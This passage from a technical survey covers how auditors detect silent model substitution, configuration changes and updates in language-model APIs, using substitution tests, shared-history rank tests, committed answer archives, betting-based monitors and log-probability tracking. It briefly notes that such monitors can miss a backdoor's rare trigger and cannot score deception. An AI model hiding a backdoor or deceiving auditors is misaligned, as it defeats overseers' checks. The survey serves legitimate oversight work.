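She compares the service with each configuration and flags it only if every comparison rejects, which means she uses the largest p-value.

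If the auditor flags a service only after rejecting every configuration on the list, the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% no matter how long the list is. Suppose an honest service uses the seventh configuration. The comparison with that configuration wrongly rejects only 5% of the time, and the other comparisons can only make a false alarm less likely. This guarantee doesn't hold if the service uses a configuration that isn't on the list.

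Accepting more system prompts lowers the test's power. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 reference answers were "yes", compared with 50 of 100 from the service, which gave a p-value of 0.6%. Suppose the auditor also accepts a system prompt under which the audited model answers "yes" 60 times out of 100. Comparing 60 with 50 gives a p-value of about 20%, so she can no longer flag the service. With more answers she could tell 50% from 60%, but she could not detect a replacement that answers "yes" exactly 60% of the time, however many answers she collected.

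Gao and colleagues used a short list of configurations, accepting both 16-bit and 32-bit weights. *API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses lists of 16 to 19 configurations that differ in temperature, truncation, penalties, system prompt and numerical precision.

### Looking for individual answers that don't fit

*API-TAIL* is designed to catch a provider that sends a fraction of its requests to a cheaper model. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the whole batch of answers, while a substitute model adds individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The method tries to remove the shift and then counts the answers that still stand out as unlikely.

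The auditor first runs each answer through the claimed model to get the probability of every token. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At position t, let sₜ be the surprisal of the token that appeared, Hₜ the average surprisal of tokens drawn from the model at that point, and σₜ² the variance. The score for the whole answer is

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

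A score near zero means the answer is about as surprising as the model's own answers usually are, and a score of 3 means it is three standard deviations more surprising.

Next, the auditor chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. This removes much of the effect of honest settings, including some unrelated to temperature. She then counts the answers that still score above 3.

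To decide how many are too many, she generates answers from the claimed model under each permitted configuration and simulates honest audits. For each configuration, she finds a count that at most 5% of the honest audits exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold, so she flags a service only if its count would be unusual under every configuration. In the experiments, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

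*API-TAIL* tested the method on 26 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers. It had classified these endpoints as honest based on the providers' descriptions and a short check that they applied the temperature setting, but nobody had verified their weights. To measure statistical power, it mixed answers from a cheaper model into answers from the claimed one. The table shows the results for audits of 200 requests.

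| Claimed model | Maximum answer length | Highest false-alarm rate | Power against 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 30 tokens | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen | 400 tokens | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma | 30 tokens | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | 400 tokens | 0.069 | 1.00 |

These figures are for one main substitute per model. Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions.

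Older tests did much worse with the same list of configurations. On short answers, the adapted Hamming test and an adapted rank-based test both had zero power against the main substitutes. The Hamming test was handicapped by having only two answers per prompt. But in a separate check with ten answers per prompt and 11 configurations, it also failed to detect the substitute, even when a quarter of the requests went to it.

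The hardest substitute to detect was the previous Qwen release, which had the same number of parameters as the claimed model. When its answers came from the developer's own platform, power on long answers never rose above 0.07, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests. This is a problem for the evaluator, who has to expect a closely related substitute. *API-TAIL* didn't test complete replacement, where the temperature step might absorb part of the difference.

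The list of configurations also has to be right. When *API-TAIL* left penalties off the list, its false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 0.269 on short answers. An earlier study by the same group had found that this endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5. Another provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An auditor who considers that provider honest would have to obtain the prompt and add it to her list.

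An outsider can't run API-TAIL on a closed model because scoring the answers and setting the threshold both require the weights. She would need a *trusted sampler*, a party or machine that holds the audited weights. She could send it the service's answers and the list of permitted configurations, and get back the count and the threshold.

Without a trusted sampler, the evaluator can measure something that settings affect less. Wang and colleagues offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks. They collect 50 choices for each of 20 tasks and use an MMD test to compare them with the reference. When they added system prompts to honest models, the test raised a false alarm only 7% of the time. It also distinguished all 630 pairs of open models and, using the official API as the reference, all 36 pairs among nine closed OpenAI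 models. But a retrained model could pick the same calendar program as before and still refuse fewer dangerous requests, so the evaluator could learn little about her March findings from a pass.

### Conversation history

In a chat service, the client sends the model the whole conversation so far with each new message, so the history is part of the prompt. If the reference answers come from fresh conversations and the service's answers come from long ones, the test compares answers to different prompts.

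In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) compared answers that nine models gave in fresh conversations with answers that the same models gave after several turns. A standard MMD test rejected all nine honest models, in 55% to 100% of repetitions. When both samples came from fresh conversations, it rejected in only 1% to 11%. Gemma-3-27B's "random digit" was 3 in 94% of answers from fresh conversations, but 7 in 77% of answers from long ones.

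Conversation history can also hide a substitution. A reseller might send the first four turns of a conversation to an expensive model and the next four to a cheap one. This would cut the bill by 52% to 61%, because the later calls include the long history and cost the most. The cheap model tends to imitate the style of the earlier replies. A classifier trained to recognize models by their writing caught DeepSeek in place of Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written all the replies, but only 72% when it took over partway through.

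Tian proposes a test called LINEUP, in which the reference shares the history of the reply under test. The auditor sends the conversation so far to the developer's official API m times and gets m reference replies. A scoring function then rates how closely each reply resembles the claimed model's writing. The reseller's reply gets a randomized rank:

u = (L + V × (E + 1)) / (m + 1)

L is the number of reference replies that score lower than the reseller's, E is the number that tie with it, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. A small u means the reseller's reply looks less like the claimed model than the references do.

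With four references and no ties, u lies between 0 and 0.2 if the reseller's reply scores lowest, between 0.2 and 0.4 if it scores second lowest, and so on. If the reseller is honest, all five replies come from the same model with the same history and settings. They are exchangeable, so the reseller's reply is equally likely to have any of the five ranks, and V spreads u evenly within each rank's interval. So u is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the scoring function. A poor scoring function reduces the test's power but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

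One turn can't provide much evidence. Even if a substitute's reply always scores lowest of the five, u is below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. The auditor therefore combines several turns into one statistic:

F = −2 Σₜ ln uₜ

Over four honest turns, F exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. If u is 0.1 on all four turns, F is 18.4, so the auditor rejects.

Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, drawing four references after each reply. After four turns, LINEUP had falsely flagged 5.6% of 160 honest sessions and detected 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute. Detection ranged from 57% to 97% depending on the pair of models. Auditing four turns cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. An MMD test that used the same references and a more sophisticated kernel detected every substitute, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The failure on honest models therefore came from using fresh conversations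 as the reference, not from MMD itself.

The scoring function determines which changes the test detects. In experiments on open models, the test seldom rejected with a classifier score when the provider had only changed the temperature or added a system prompt. With a score based on the claimed model's token probabilities, it rejected in every session where the temperature had changed. An auditor who only wants to know which model is answering should use the classifier score, but one who needs to verify the exact configuration should use the token probabilities if she can get them.

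LINEUP also assumes that the service doesn't change between the reply and the references. In an earlier run, Tian collected the references two to four days after the replies, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. Tian attributes this to the delay, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject three or more of 24 honest sessions about 12% of the time by chance. The earlier run also used a different reasoning effort setting from the later one, so the two are hard to compare. The result is a good reason to collect references promptly, but it doesn't show how quickly they go out of date.

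LINEUP can audit a reseller but not the developer, because its reference is whatever the official API serves at that moment, even if the developer has replaced the March model. To audit the developer this way, the evaluator would need someone other than the developer to run the March weights on each new conversation.

### What a reference must record

A reference is of little use later if nobody knows how it was produced. Papers often omit these details. Among 2,257 papers that ran open models locally and released no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the inference engine. They recommend recording different details for models that researchers run themselves, services that a provider manages, and routers that choose among providers. An auditor of a closed model may need some details from all three sets.

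| Part of the record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Input | System prompt, full conversation history, files, tool definitions and the template that combines them |
| Sampling | Temperature, truncation, penalties, maximum length, reasoning effort and any watermark |
| Model and software | Model ID, hash and precision of the weights, engine and version, hardware, batching and caching settings |
| Filters and routing | Platform, classifier version, model that answered each request, stop reasons, retries and fallbacks |
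| Output | Unedited text, tokens if available, metadata and the time of each request |

The auditor should record each setting's actual value rather than "default", since defaults differ between engines. She should also keep the text exactly as it arrived, because even a missing space at the start of each answer can trigger a false alarm.

The evaluator can record her own requests and the answers, but she usually can't see the engine, the precision, the classifier version or a hidden system prompt. Pape and colleagues suggest that providers return a system fingerprint, a code that lets users track changes to the software behind the service. A dishonest provider could forge the fingerprint, but it would help an auditor notice changes that an honest provider forgot to mention. The evaluator should ask for the remaining details during the March audit, while the provider can still read them from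 the running system.

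## Earlier API samples as the reference

The simplest reference for a closed model is a set of answers that the auditor saved during the audit. Gao and colleagues suggest using one to check whether a service has changed over time. The auditor needs no help from the developer, but when she collects the answers she has to anticipate what she may want to check months later.

### Early comparisons

Researchers started saving ChatGPT's answers within months of its release. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded its answers to questions from 21 benchmarks on monthly and daily schedules. In the best-known comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. The models are long out of date, but the study is still a good guide to what an archive should contain.

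In one task, the models had to classify each of 1,000 numbers as prime or composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 labeled nearly every number composite, which was correct about half the time because half of the numbers were prime. It would have scored nearly 100% if all the numbers had been composite.

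Because Chen and colleagues kept the full answers, they could see what had gone wrong. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and only 4 in June, so the June version was skipping the reasoning. Without the request for reasoning, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%. Much of the larger drop came from the model's response to one instruction, but an archive of scores alone would have made it look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

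OpenAI still offered both versions through its API at the time, so Chen and colleagues could query either one. An auditor can't count on a provider to keep the older version available.

### Building the archive

The archive should contain the prompts behind each finding and a varied set of ordinary prompts, because further training can change answers on unrelated topics. More prompts help, since the power of Gao and colleagues' test rose steadily as they went from one prompt to 100, with ten answers to each. The auditor also needs several answers to each prompt.

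The provider may have logged the archived prompts, so the auditor can hold back some prompts for later. Suppose she writes 400 dangerous requests, picks 200 at random and sends only those in March. In September she sends the other 200, which the provider has never seen, and compares the two refusal rates. Since she divided the requests at random, the rates should be similar if the service hasn't changed.

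Held-back prompts make the comparison less precise. If the model refuses the same 90% of requests every time and answers the rest, resending the March prompts would give exactly the same refusal rate, while the rates on two random halves of the prompts would typically differ by about three percentage points. Held-back prompts also work only for scores such as refusals, not for the Hamming test, which compares answers to the same prompt.

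The auditor should save any metadata along with the settings and raw responses, since even the number of input tokens can be useful. The standard template for Llama-3.1 inserts the current date into the prompt, and Gao and colleagues found from the token counts that the services they tested were not using it. Together started using it later that year, which changed the model's input.

Timestamps matter because a slow collection may span a change in the service. Gao and colleagues aimed to collect 250 answers per prompt within 24 hours, but rate limits and failed requests interfered. On Groq, they collected one model's answers to the Wikipedia prompts between July 4 and August 13. Such an archive could mix two versions of a service. The auditor can check hers by running the two-sample test on its earlier and later halves.

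Saving raw answers also protects the auditor against changes in scoring. Auditors often use another language model as a judge, and that model can change too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The items never change, so any shift in their scores must come from the judge. In Li's experiments, this method detected when one Gemini judge was replaced by another in all 60 runs. An auditor who has saved the March answers can also have September's judge score both sets.

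When the archive is complete, the auditor should make a *commitment* to it by giving a hash to a third party, such as the regulator, who records the date. Any later change to the archive can then be detected. Ideally, she should add a random string to each record, hash the records separately and then hash the list of hashes. This lets her reveal one record without revealing the rest, and prevents anyone from identifying a secret prompt by hashing guesses. She should also include the held-back prompts in the commitment, to prove that she didn't choose them after seeing the September service.

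A commitment doesn't prove that the answers were genuine. A developer accused of switching models could say that the auditor made them up. At the end of the audit, the auditor can prevent this by asking the developer to check the answers against its own logs and sign the same hash.

### What the archive proves

The archive is evidence of how the service behaved on the collection dates. If the September answers match it, the test has detected no change in the service's behavior since March. But the service may not have been running the audited model in March.

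Archived API samples reflect any substitution that was already in place when they were collected. Suppose the developer gave the evaluator the full-precision model through a private interface while the public service was already running a quantized copy. If she collects her archive from the public service, the September test will pass because the service is still running the quantized copy, even though her findings describe the full-precision model.

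The auditor can narrow this gap by collecting the archive during the audit session. She uses the same interface, account and settings for both, mixes the archive prompts with the audit prompts in random order, and adds the transcripts behind her findings to the archive. The audited model is whichever model produced those findings, so the archive comes from the same model unless the provider switched models between requests. She should select the archived answers herself, because a developer could leave out inconvenient ones.

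An archive from a private interface may be a poor reference for the public service, which can have different safeguards. The evaluator should also collect an archive through an ordinary account on the same days and compare the two. If they differ, she finds out in March, while the developer can still explain why. If they match, she has some evidence that the public was using the audited model at the time of the audit, and she can use the public archive for later tests.

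### How a frozen archive limits later tests

The archive can't grow after March. Let n be the number of archived answers and m the number of new ones. If s² is the variance of whatever she measures and the answers are independent, the difference between the two averages has variance

s² (1/n + 1/m)

Collecting more new answers shrinks 1/m, but the variance can never fall below s²/n. For a refusal rate near 90%, s² is about 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The table shows the approximate smallest change in that rate that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time.

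| Archived answers | 250 new answers | 2,500 new answers | Unlimited new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 7.5 points | 5.6 points | 5.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.9 points | 3.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 2,500 | 5.6 points | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |

With 250 archived answers, even unlimited new sampling can't reliably reveal a drop in refusals from 90% to 85%.

Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the MMD. When they kept the service's sample at 250 answers and enlarged the reference sample from 250 to 10,000, power rose only slightly. Likewise, an auditor with a small archive would gain little power by collecting more new answers from the service.

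It therefore makes sense to collect a much larger archive than any single test seems to need. If the archive is ten times the size of each later sample, the standard error is only about 5% higher than with an unlimited archive. Collecting short answers is cheap. Gao and colleagues estimated that an audit with 50 answers to each of 25 prompts would cost less than $5 at 2024 prices, even from the most expensive service they tested. Long answers from a reasoning model cost much more.

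### Testing every day

A regulator who asks one question in September needs only one test, but an auditor who wants to know when a service changed has to keep testing, and false alarms add up. If she tests every day at the 5% level, she should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if the service never changes.

The number of false alarms can be far from that average, because every test uses the same archive. Suppose she has 250 archived answers and collects 250 new ones each day. She should expect about two false alarms a year if the refusal rate in the archive happens to equal the model's true rate, but about 80 if it is off by two standard errors, or 3.8 percentage points. She can't tell from the archive alone how far off its rate is.

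The simplest remedy is to divide a 5% false-alarm budget for the whole year among the 365 tests, so each one rejects only if its p-value is below about 0.00014. With B random shuffles, a permutation test that counts the real arrangement can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so she needs at least 7,299 shuffles a day. These take little computing time, but the stricter threshold seriously reduces the test's power. With 250 answers on each side, the smallest change in the refusal rate she could detect 80% of the time rises from 7.5 to about 12.5 points.

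Daily sampling can also become expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that a project called DailyBench tried to run a standard benchmark on five services every day but stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

Some monitoring systems rerun an ordinary test whenever new data arrive, without correcting for the repeated testing. Li tried this with a test at the 5% level, comparing a judge's scores with human labels over a rolling window. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

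### Testing by betting

An *anytime-valid* test lets the auditor check the result after every answer and stop at any point, while keeping the total false-alarm rate below 5%. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents one for a regulator who has certified a model and can afterward reach it only through an API.

The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, she gets one answer from the baseline model and one from the current service, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Call the two scores b and b′. A betting function φ, which she must fix before seeing these scores, determines how her wealth W changes:

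W_new = W_old × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here ε is the amount of change she will tolerate. She raises an alarm if her wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate α of 5%.

In the earlier yes/no example with ε = 0, suppose she bets that the service now returns "yes" less often, setting φ to 0.2 for "yes" and −0.2 for "no". If the baseline returns "yes" and the service returns "no", her wealth is multiplied by 1.4. In the opposite case it is multiplied by 0.6, and if the answers match, it stays the same. For an unchanged service, the two kinds of mismatch are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long she plays, so raising an alarm only at $20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

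If the baseline outputs "yes" 70% of the time and the service 50%, the auditor wins on 35% of the pairs and loses on 15%. Her wealth grows by about 4% per pair and typically reaches 20 after around 73 pairs.

The tolerance works similarly. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between the two score distributions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) over all permitted betting functions φ. If that distance is at most the tolerance ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε) / exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain from a change within the tolerance.

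Nobody knows how a service will change, so Richter and colleagues use a small neural network as the betting function. They retrain it after each batch of answers and use it only on later batches.

To test the method, they fine-tuned three small open models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on harmful answers, saving ten checkpoints of each. They then compared the toxicity of each checkpoint's output with that of the original model. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered Llama checkpoints almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered ones. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

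They also trained Llama on five groups of apparently harmless tasks. This time they set the tolerance to the distance that a change in sampling settings would produce, and the test still detected all five versions. The most toxic one had learned tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was even more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. An auditor therefore has reason to retest safety behavior after an update meant to affect something else.

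The experiments also included an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, rerun after every batch. It raised false alarms in 2 of 24 runs for two of the three models, while the betting test raised one for one model and none for the others. With so few runs, this is weak evidence for the betting test, but the test's mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on these results.

The method can miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a rare trigger sets off. It also needs a reliable scoring function, which nobody has for behavior such as deception.

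### Running out of archived answers

The betting test sends every prompt to both the baseline and the current service, so the baseline model must stay available. The auditor of a closed model can use archived answers instead, but each only once. At ten pairs a day, an archive of 2,500 answers would last 250 days. She also must not use archived answers from future pairs when choosing her bets.

If the auditor reuses the archive, the bets are no longer fair. Suppose the model's true refusal rate is 90%, but it refused 92% of the time in the archive by chance. A bettor who repeatedly compares new answers with the archive will eventually make a large profit from that two-point gap, even though the service hasn't changed.

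Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, offer a partial solution. They wanted to monitor systems such as a newly installed AI scribe in a hospital, where there is only one stream of data and a limited record of normal behavior. After each new answer X, their method computes

r = f(X) − the average of f over the n archived answers

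where f is a function that the monitor expects to be higher after a change. The monitor can keep adjusting f as it learns from new answers, but it must not use the archive to do so. It bets a fraction λ on r being positive and updates the evidence M:

M_new = (1 + M_old) × (1 + λr)

Adding 1 starts a new bet at every step, in case the change has only just happened. The alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α.

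This gives a weaker guarantee than Richter and colleagues' test. False alarms will happen eventually, but the first should take at least 1/α answers on average. At ten answers a day, an auditor who wants an average of at least a year between false alarms would set α to 1/3,650.

The guarantee is also only approximate for a finite archive and becomes exact as the archive grows without limit. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, as few as 30 reference items kept false alarms under control. An auditor who plans to monitor a service for years should still collect far more, because a longer run gives the bettor more time to exploit chance errors in the archive.

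### A change without a new model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 without any change to the weights. On August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in). This affected 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

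The other two faults began in late August. A configuration error sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. A compiler bug sometimes caused the software to discard the most probable token. This bug depended on details such as the batch size, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand and that the faults alone were to blame. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic began investigating only after weeks of user complaints.

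An outside auditor would have struggled too. Suppose a share w of requests goes to faulty servers with output distribution F, while the rest get normal answers from P. The service's distribution is then Q = (1 − w)P + wF, and

MMD²(P, Q) = w² × MMD²(P, F)

If 16% of requests go to a faulty server, the squared distance is 2.6% of what it would be if all of them did. To detect the fault, the auditor would need roughly 39 times as many answers in both the archive and the new sample. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, she would need about 16,000 times as many.

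The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. As a result, some users got many bad answers while others got none. An auditor who asked all her questions in one session might have seen no faulty answers or almost only faulty ones. She should spread her requests over many sessions and several days. If answers within a session may be related, she should shuffle whole sessions in the permutation test, because individual answers are no longer exchangeable.

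Bad timing could also have spoiled the archive. If she had collected it during the worst hour of August 31, about one in six reference answers would have come from a misconfigured server. A large enough test in October might then have flagged Anthropic's repair as a change in the service.

Comparing platforms can help her find the cause. On Amazon Bedrock, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's platform it affected fewer than 0.0004%. If answers from the developer's own API drift from the archive while those from Amazon and Google don't, a fault in the developer's infrastructure is more likely than new weights. This works only if she archived answers from each platform in March, and even then it isn't conclusive, because a developer may update the platforms at different times.

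### New prompts and retired versions

If someone publishes a new jailbreak in August, the evaluator can try it on the September service, but she can't learn from the archive how the March model would have responded. Held-back prompts don't help, because they come from the same pool as the ones she sent. The archive also can't supply references for new conversations, because a reference answer must follow the same conversation history.

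An auditor can add to her archive by pinning a version, which means requesting a specific snapshot by name instead of the latest model. She can do this only while the provider keeps serving that snapshot. But answers collected in June come from whatever model the provider was serving under that name in June, which may not be the one that answered in March. Before adding them, she should resend some of the March prompts and check that the answers still match, though the new answers will be only as trustworthy as that check.

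Even a specific model name can later point to a different model, as the dated Gemini name did in 2025. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company announced the change in its changelog, and Chauvin and colleagues independently detected it from the service's outputs. An auditor who reads changelogs can learn of some replacements without running a test.

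Once the provider retires a version, the auditor can't collect any more of its answers for her archive. If the provider also withdraws the name, there is no service left to compare with the March answers. She can still compare them with the successor's answers, which may show which behaviors changed. But similar answers to the March prompts wouldn't show that the audit's findings apply to the successor, so she would have to audit the new model and start another archive.

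## Compact baselines from log-probabilities, single tokens and output signatures

Collecting full answers every day is expensive, and a few hundred of them may not reveal a small change. An auditor can instead store a few sensitive measurements, such as the probabilities for a single token. Some of these compact baselines only show whether a service still behaves as it did when she took the baseline. Others help link an output to a particular model.

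The evaluator may need only a change detector, provided she records the baseline during her March audit and stores it as carefully as she would an archive of full answers.

### Tracking log-probabilities

A sampled answer shows only which token was drawn. Some APIs also return log-probabilities for the leading candidates, which contain much more information. Suppose the probability of "yes" falls from 70% to 69%. An evaluator using sampled answers would need about 33,000 from each distribution to detect the change 80% of the time. The log-probability falls from −0.357 to −0.371, so if repeated readings vary by about 0.01, ten from each distribution will usually reveal the difference.

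The readings do vary, because rounding on the server depends on what else it is processing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore compare averages. They send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token of output and record the log-probabilities that come back. For each token i, let aᵢ be its average log-probability in the baseline and bᵢ its average in the new sample. With n different tokens in all, the test statistic is

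S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If three tokens have shifted by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, S is 0.02. An API lists only the top few tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. When a response lacks a token, Chauvin and colleagues fill in the lowest value listed in that response, since the missing value can't be higher. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

The TinyChange benchmark tests how small a change the method can detect. It contains 58 altered copies of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some copies were trained for 1 to 512 more steps, with one conversation per step. Others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. The training conversations were ordinary chats between users and GPT-4, which makes the resulting changes realistic and hard to notice.

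The benchmark scores each method by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the method scores a comparison of the original with an altered copy higher than a comparison of the original with itself. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly tests for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
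| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test with the Hamming kernel | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower price. Its advantage over the MMD test is much larger, since it could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the MMD test could do so only when half the weights were removed. All the methods performed poorly at detecting changes from LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adds a small set of adjustable weights to the model. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training.

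The choice of prompt hardly mattered. Of the 16 prompts that Chauvin and colleagues tried, the longest gave an AUC only about one percentage point higher than the shortest. An auditor can therefore use her own varied prompts instead of "x", which a provider could easily recognize.

### How often services change without notice

Because the method is so cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could query 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

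They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. The strict threshold probably hid many smaller changes, but the count also includes some duplicates, since two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same endpoint.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The researchers found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, which they watched for a combined 6.9 years. If changes happen at random and at a steady rate, this result is still compatible with up to about 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year. The closed models that changed included Grok 4 at xAI and GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform. The GPT-4o case shows that a model can change at one host while the developer's own service stays stable.

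Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Some changes may have been harmless. On one endpoint at Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had altered how it converts tokens to text.

Two later studies suggest that OpenAI's pinned versions can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, in which Chauvin and colleagues had seen no change in 2025. An effect that averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. After checking the protocol and the model name, the study concluded that a silent model update was the only plausible explanation. But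 a fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight exact zeros, so this is weak evidence of new weights.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) also got different results from a pinned GPT-4.1 snapshot in two rounds of testing. OpenAI acknowledges in its documents that it can change how it serves an unchanged model. The documents give dates for new and retired versions but not for these changes, so the study could not confirm that one had happened between the two rounds.

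### Limits of log-probability tracking

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) returned them. These included all the available xAI models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, but a developer can withdraw the feature or make it more expensive. For example, on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

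An auditor who looks at only the first token can also miss a change. A provider could shorten its answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which might leave the first token unaffected. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a pinned model set to a low level of thinking reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none of them in a later run. One of the biases under study had halved, while a related one was exactly the same, so an auditor who tracked only the second bias would have missed the change.

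Log-probability tracking detects change, but it does not identify the model or show whether the change came from new weights or new hardware. An alarm gives the evaluator reason to rerun her refusal tests and ask the developer what happened. If she has hourly readings, she can also say when the change occurred.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, for services that return only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first output token.

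At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can break such a tie. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each has a probability of 50%, and an update then raises the first token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises to only 50.25%, which would take a very large sample to detect. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%.

The effect is easy to derive for two tokens. Let p be the probability of the first token, T the temperature and δ a small change in the gap between the two scores. The change moves p by about p(1 − p)δ/T. The variance of a single draw is p(1 − p). Squaring the shift and dividing it by the variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio of one answer:

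SNR² = p(1 − p) × (δ/T)²

If the two tokens are exactly tied, p(1 − p) is ¼ at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as T falls. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as T falls, much faster than 1/T² grows, so the signal disappears. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tokens. At very low temperatures, border inputs are extremely sensitive and ordinary prompts are useless.

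Exact ties between scores are fairly common in practice because computers round the scores and the rounding varies with server load. Without rounding, ties should almost never happen. B3IT finds them by sending thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer.

The simplest test then reports a change if any token appears in only the old answers or only the new ones. Suppose an unchanged service gives each of two tokens half the time, and the auditor has ten answers from each period. The probability that all ten answers from one period are the same token is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. This could happen in either period, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.4%. If a change makes the service always give one of the two tokens, the test misses it only if all ten old answers were that token, which has a probability of about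 0.1%.

Ten answers per test would make frequent monitoring more expensive, so B3IT collects only three. The probability that three answers miss one of the two tokens is 2 × (½)³, or 25%, which is far too high a false-alarm rate. B3IT therefore uses five prompts. For each prompt, it measures the total variation distance between the 50 stored answers and the three new ones, and then it averages the five distances.

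If the stored answers are evenly split, three identical new answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. For an unchanged service, the average reaches 0.5 only if the three new answers are identical to each other on all five prompts, which has a probability of (¼)⁵, or about 0.1%. This assumes that the answers are independent, but at temperature zero much of the variation comes from server load, so requests sent at the same moment may agree more often. An auditor would do well to spread the requests out over time.

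On TinyChange, extended to nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, an MMD test at temperature zero, reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT had an AUC of 0.87 even when the only change was a single training step.

### B3IT on commercial services

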